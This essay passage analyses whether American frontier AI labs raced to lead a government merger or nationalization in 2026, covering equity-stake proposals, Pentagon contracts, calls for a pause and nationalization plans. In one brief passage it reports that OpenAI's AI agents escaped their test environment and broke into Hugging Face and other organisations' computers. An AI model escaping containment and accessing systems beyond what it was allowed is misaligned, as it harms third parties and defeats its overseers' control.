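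OpenAI also kept a good deal of control. The contract allows all lawful uses but limits the models to the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems and its staff stay involved. The company can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. When a developer asked whether these contracts would require OpenAI to hand over an AGI, its head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said no. "We control which models we deploy," she said, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

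In the same public discussion, Altman gave the clearest view of nationalization on record from the head of a leading lab. He said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. He had thought about the government taking over, but said it didn't "seem super likely on the current trajectory". He was discussing a government project in general and did not say which lab would lead it.

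Other executives were more worried. Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company that supplies the military and does not train frontier models. Lichtenberg reported in June that Karp had been warning the heads of big technology companies for six months that the government would nationalize their companies. Futurism reported that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, replied "Good point" to a similar warning from Karp earlier in the year. Karp wanted companies to be more careful about boasting that AI lets them fire people, because such boasts feed public anger. On that view, companies facing a likely takeover should try to make it less popular, and building a better model faster could make it more popular.

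Altman's main proposal to the government was a public ownership stake. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that he first suggested it to Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with officials in the spring of 2026. By July, the idea was that OpenAI and every other leading American developer would each give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Five percent of OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, and $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking from investors in September. Altman said the reports about the 5 percent offer contained many inaccuracies.

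An equal contribution from every lab would not make any of them the champion. People in the industry suspected a different motive. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) quotes one of them as saying, "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you." Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) suggests that the offer could improve relations with the administration and reduce public hostility. If either is right, the stake would raise OpenAI's value as an independent company, which would help it in merger negotiations but would benefit it just as much if no merger happened.

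A person familiar with Anthropic's discussions with the government told the Washington Examiner that the company had not entered into "any conversations around equity". The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* reported something similar in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* pointed out that this report also relied on an unnamed source, and Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei preferred to share the gains through taxes, which would redistribute money without giving the government a vote in the company. Fortune (2026) reported that he proposed a basic income paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the capital gains tax.

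### Would public ownership make a merger likelier?

A small stake in the labs would change the government's interests more than its powers. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. If the government held the same share of every lab, it would gain nothing when one lab took customers from another, but it would bear part of the cost when two labs trained similar models. It might then find a merger appealing, but it couldn't order one with 5 percent of the votes.

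Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund, which would have votes and board seats. According to NOTUS, that would effectively bring the companies under federal control. With half the votes in each lab, the fund would be in a position closer to that of Google, which owned both Brain and DeepMind when it merged them. The bill doesn't call for a merger, and Congress has not passed it, but of all the ownership proposals it would do the most to make a merger practical.

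Trump's version relied on voluntary contributions, and it is unclear how far it got. He said that all the major companies would discuss it at the White House the following week, but officials told the Washington Examiner that nobody had scheduled the meeting. Several labs were surprised to hear that they were in talks, so they are unlikely to have sped up their research in expectation of the plan.

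### Google, xAI and Meta

Google did not publicly seek a special role. In early May its DeepMind lab agreed to government testing, along with Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). During the dispute in February, the Pentagon regarded Google's Gemini as a possible replacement for Claude if Google accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms that Anthropic had rejected. Slashdot counted 856 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI who signed a letter urging their bosses to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. A lab that gave officials everything they wanted might lose some of the researchers whose work made it a strong candidate.

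xAI would have a better chance if officials chose a champion by political trust. It had already agreed to put its Grok model into classified systems before the February deadline, although Axios reported doubts that Grok could fully replace Claude. Transformer reported that ten administration officials may hold up to $43.8 million in stock in xAI or SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. These facts suggest access to the government, but they don't show that xAI ever tried to lead a merger. It declined to comment on the share talks.

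Meta attended the White House meetings and signed the Accord. Neither Meta nor Google indicated that it would join Altman's proposed fund. None of the five labs bought one of the others, so there is no American parallel to the defensive purchases that Gorton and colleagues studied.

Being treated as a major lab may still have some value. In August, officials met the largest companies at the White House to settle how the government would oversee frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy that the rules stayed secret. Labs that weren't at the meeting can't easily prepare for rules they haven't seen. They might hurry to be recognised as part of the industry, as Honda did in 1963, but the five largest labs already had that recognition.

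Some companies' leaders spent heavily on political influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman also gave to Leading the Future, a committee that campaigns against strict AI rules. Asked about those donations, Altman said that OpenAI needed to "fight back" against its competitors, although Leading the Future was set up before the rival network that Anthropic backs. Political goodwill would help a lab that wanted to lead a merger, but it would also help one that wanted lighter regulation or faster approval of its models. The labs had those two aims well before anyone in the White House talked about owning shares.

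### Asking for a slowdown

In June Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, in case self-improving AI arrives before institutions are ready. In July 1,386 employees of AI labs signed a statement on pacing. Days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected this and similar warnings. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence.

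These appeals are weaker evidence against the racing argument than they seem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both prefer restraint and still race, because a firm that slows down alone does worse. That holds whether they are racing for customers or for control of a merged body. A pause could even suit a lab that wanted to lead the merged body, if it came while that lab was ahead, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up before officials chose a leader.

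The employees' statement is different because most of its signers would gain nothing from control of a merged lab, whichever company got it. It shows how many people inside the labs worry about the speed of AI development, but it doesn't reveal their employers' motives. It could still affect what the labs do. OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman in 2023, so a chief executive who planned to race for the lead role would have to consider whether enough staff would go along.

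Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence than appeals. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the Accord, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions. But the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

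OpenAI's June policy paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, supports part of that criticism. It called for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models, but said the evaluators should not be able to approve or block releases. It also argued that the government has things no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and secure computing. OpenAI therefore wanted a close partnership in which it would keep the final decision on its own models. A lab that wanted the government to put it in charge of a merged project might be expected to offer the government more than that.

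The labs have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate. An exemption would give them some of the benefits of a merger, such as the ability to slow down together, without deciding which of them leads. If they could agree on a common pace, the government would also have less reason to impose one by merging them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. Competition law exists partly because companies allowed to coordinate for a good purpose can also use the chance to limit competition. The labs would benefit from weaker competition whether or not they expected a merger, so the request doesn't show whether they expect one.

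In July, Amodei opposed banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs like Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal. A company that wanted to become a protected national champion would be more likely to support such a ban.

### Proposals to nationalise the labs

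None of the main public proposals explains how to choose a lead lab. The fullest plan, by Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders, was published on Schneier on Security. Under it, the government would take over failed AI companies and separate their research from their data centres, which locally or regionally owned utilities would run. Staff would move to civil service pay, and executives would get no golden parachute.

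That plan would discourage racing for the lead role because it would offer an executive little money and only limited authority under congressional supervision. A lab that overspent to get ahead would also be more likely to fail and become a candidate for takeover. Schneier and Sanders object to the labs' "perpetually dueling training runs" and would limit spending on training according to its public benefit. They would therefore probably slow AI development as well as reduce the incentive to race.

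The journalist Spencer Ackerman has also called for nationalization, in the news outlet Zeteo. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than the senator's half share. It focuses on who should benefit if AI destroys large numbers of jobs. Which lab has the best model matters little to that argument, and the public could own each lab separately.

Adam Thierer opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI firms in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks both make the same mistake of assuming that AI is too important to leave to competing firms. He argues that competition among many companies shows which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches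 to develop. He would handle the risks with broad taxes and general regulations instead.

South Korea's contest gives that objection some support, because backing a single team in January would have shut out Motif. Schneier and Sanders regard the best models as largely interchangeable, so they could reply that much of the labs' spending buys near-duplicates. Who is right depends on how much the labs' research differs. A public project could save money without losing much if the labs mostly repeat one another, but if their ideas differ, the officials' choice could make the country miss discoveries without anyone knowing.

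These proposals give lab leaders little help in predicting how the government would choose a national champion. One would have it act when labs fail in the market, another would have it take an equal share of each large company, and Thierer would have officials choose no firm at all. None gives leaders reason to think that being a month ahead would decide who runs the merged lab.

### Customers, investors and China

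Commercial pressure alone gave the labs very strong reasons to move fast. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's annualized revenue approached $47 billion in May, 47 times its level in early 2025. OpenAI's target valuation in September was 64 percent higher than in its March funding round. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and included a warning that the company's technology could pose existential risks. A lab that fell behind during these months stood to lose customers and investors immediately, whereas a merger was only a possibility.

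Public statements also cite rivalry with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This shows that Anthropic wanted to deny China its models, but not that it trained new ones faster. Companies that want the government to leave them alone also have an interest in talking about China.

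There is little evidence that any lab raced to become the company around which the others would be merged. Altman had thought about nationalization, Karp had warned other executives about it, and OpenAI moved quickly to take on work that Anthropic was losing. But OpenAI asked for equal terms for its rivals, Anthropic took the government to court, and no lab is known to have changed its research plans because of the share talks. The known responses to the threat of state control were contracts, donations, lawsuits and offers of stock. A hidden motive remains possible, because a lab seeking the lead role would train much the same models as one competing for customers.

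Altman's words suggest that the prospect of a merger added little incentive to race. If "not super likely" means a 10 percent chance of a merger, and the other figures from the first section hold, an effort to get ahead is worth about 0.8 percent of the control prize, down from 4 percent. If the Pentagon dispute also convinced lab leaders that a technical lead would decide the choice of champion only one time in four, the figure falls to 0.4 percent. That could still matter a little to someone who values control very highly, but it would be hard to notice next to the pressure from customers and investors.

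Internal documents could change this assessment. Records from 2026 might show whether executives, when setting research budgets, discussed who would lead a merged lab, just as testimony in Musk's lawsuit provided details of OpenAI's 2023 talks with Anthropic.
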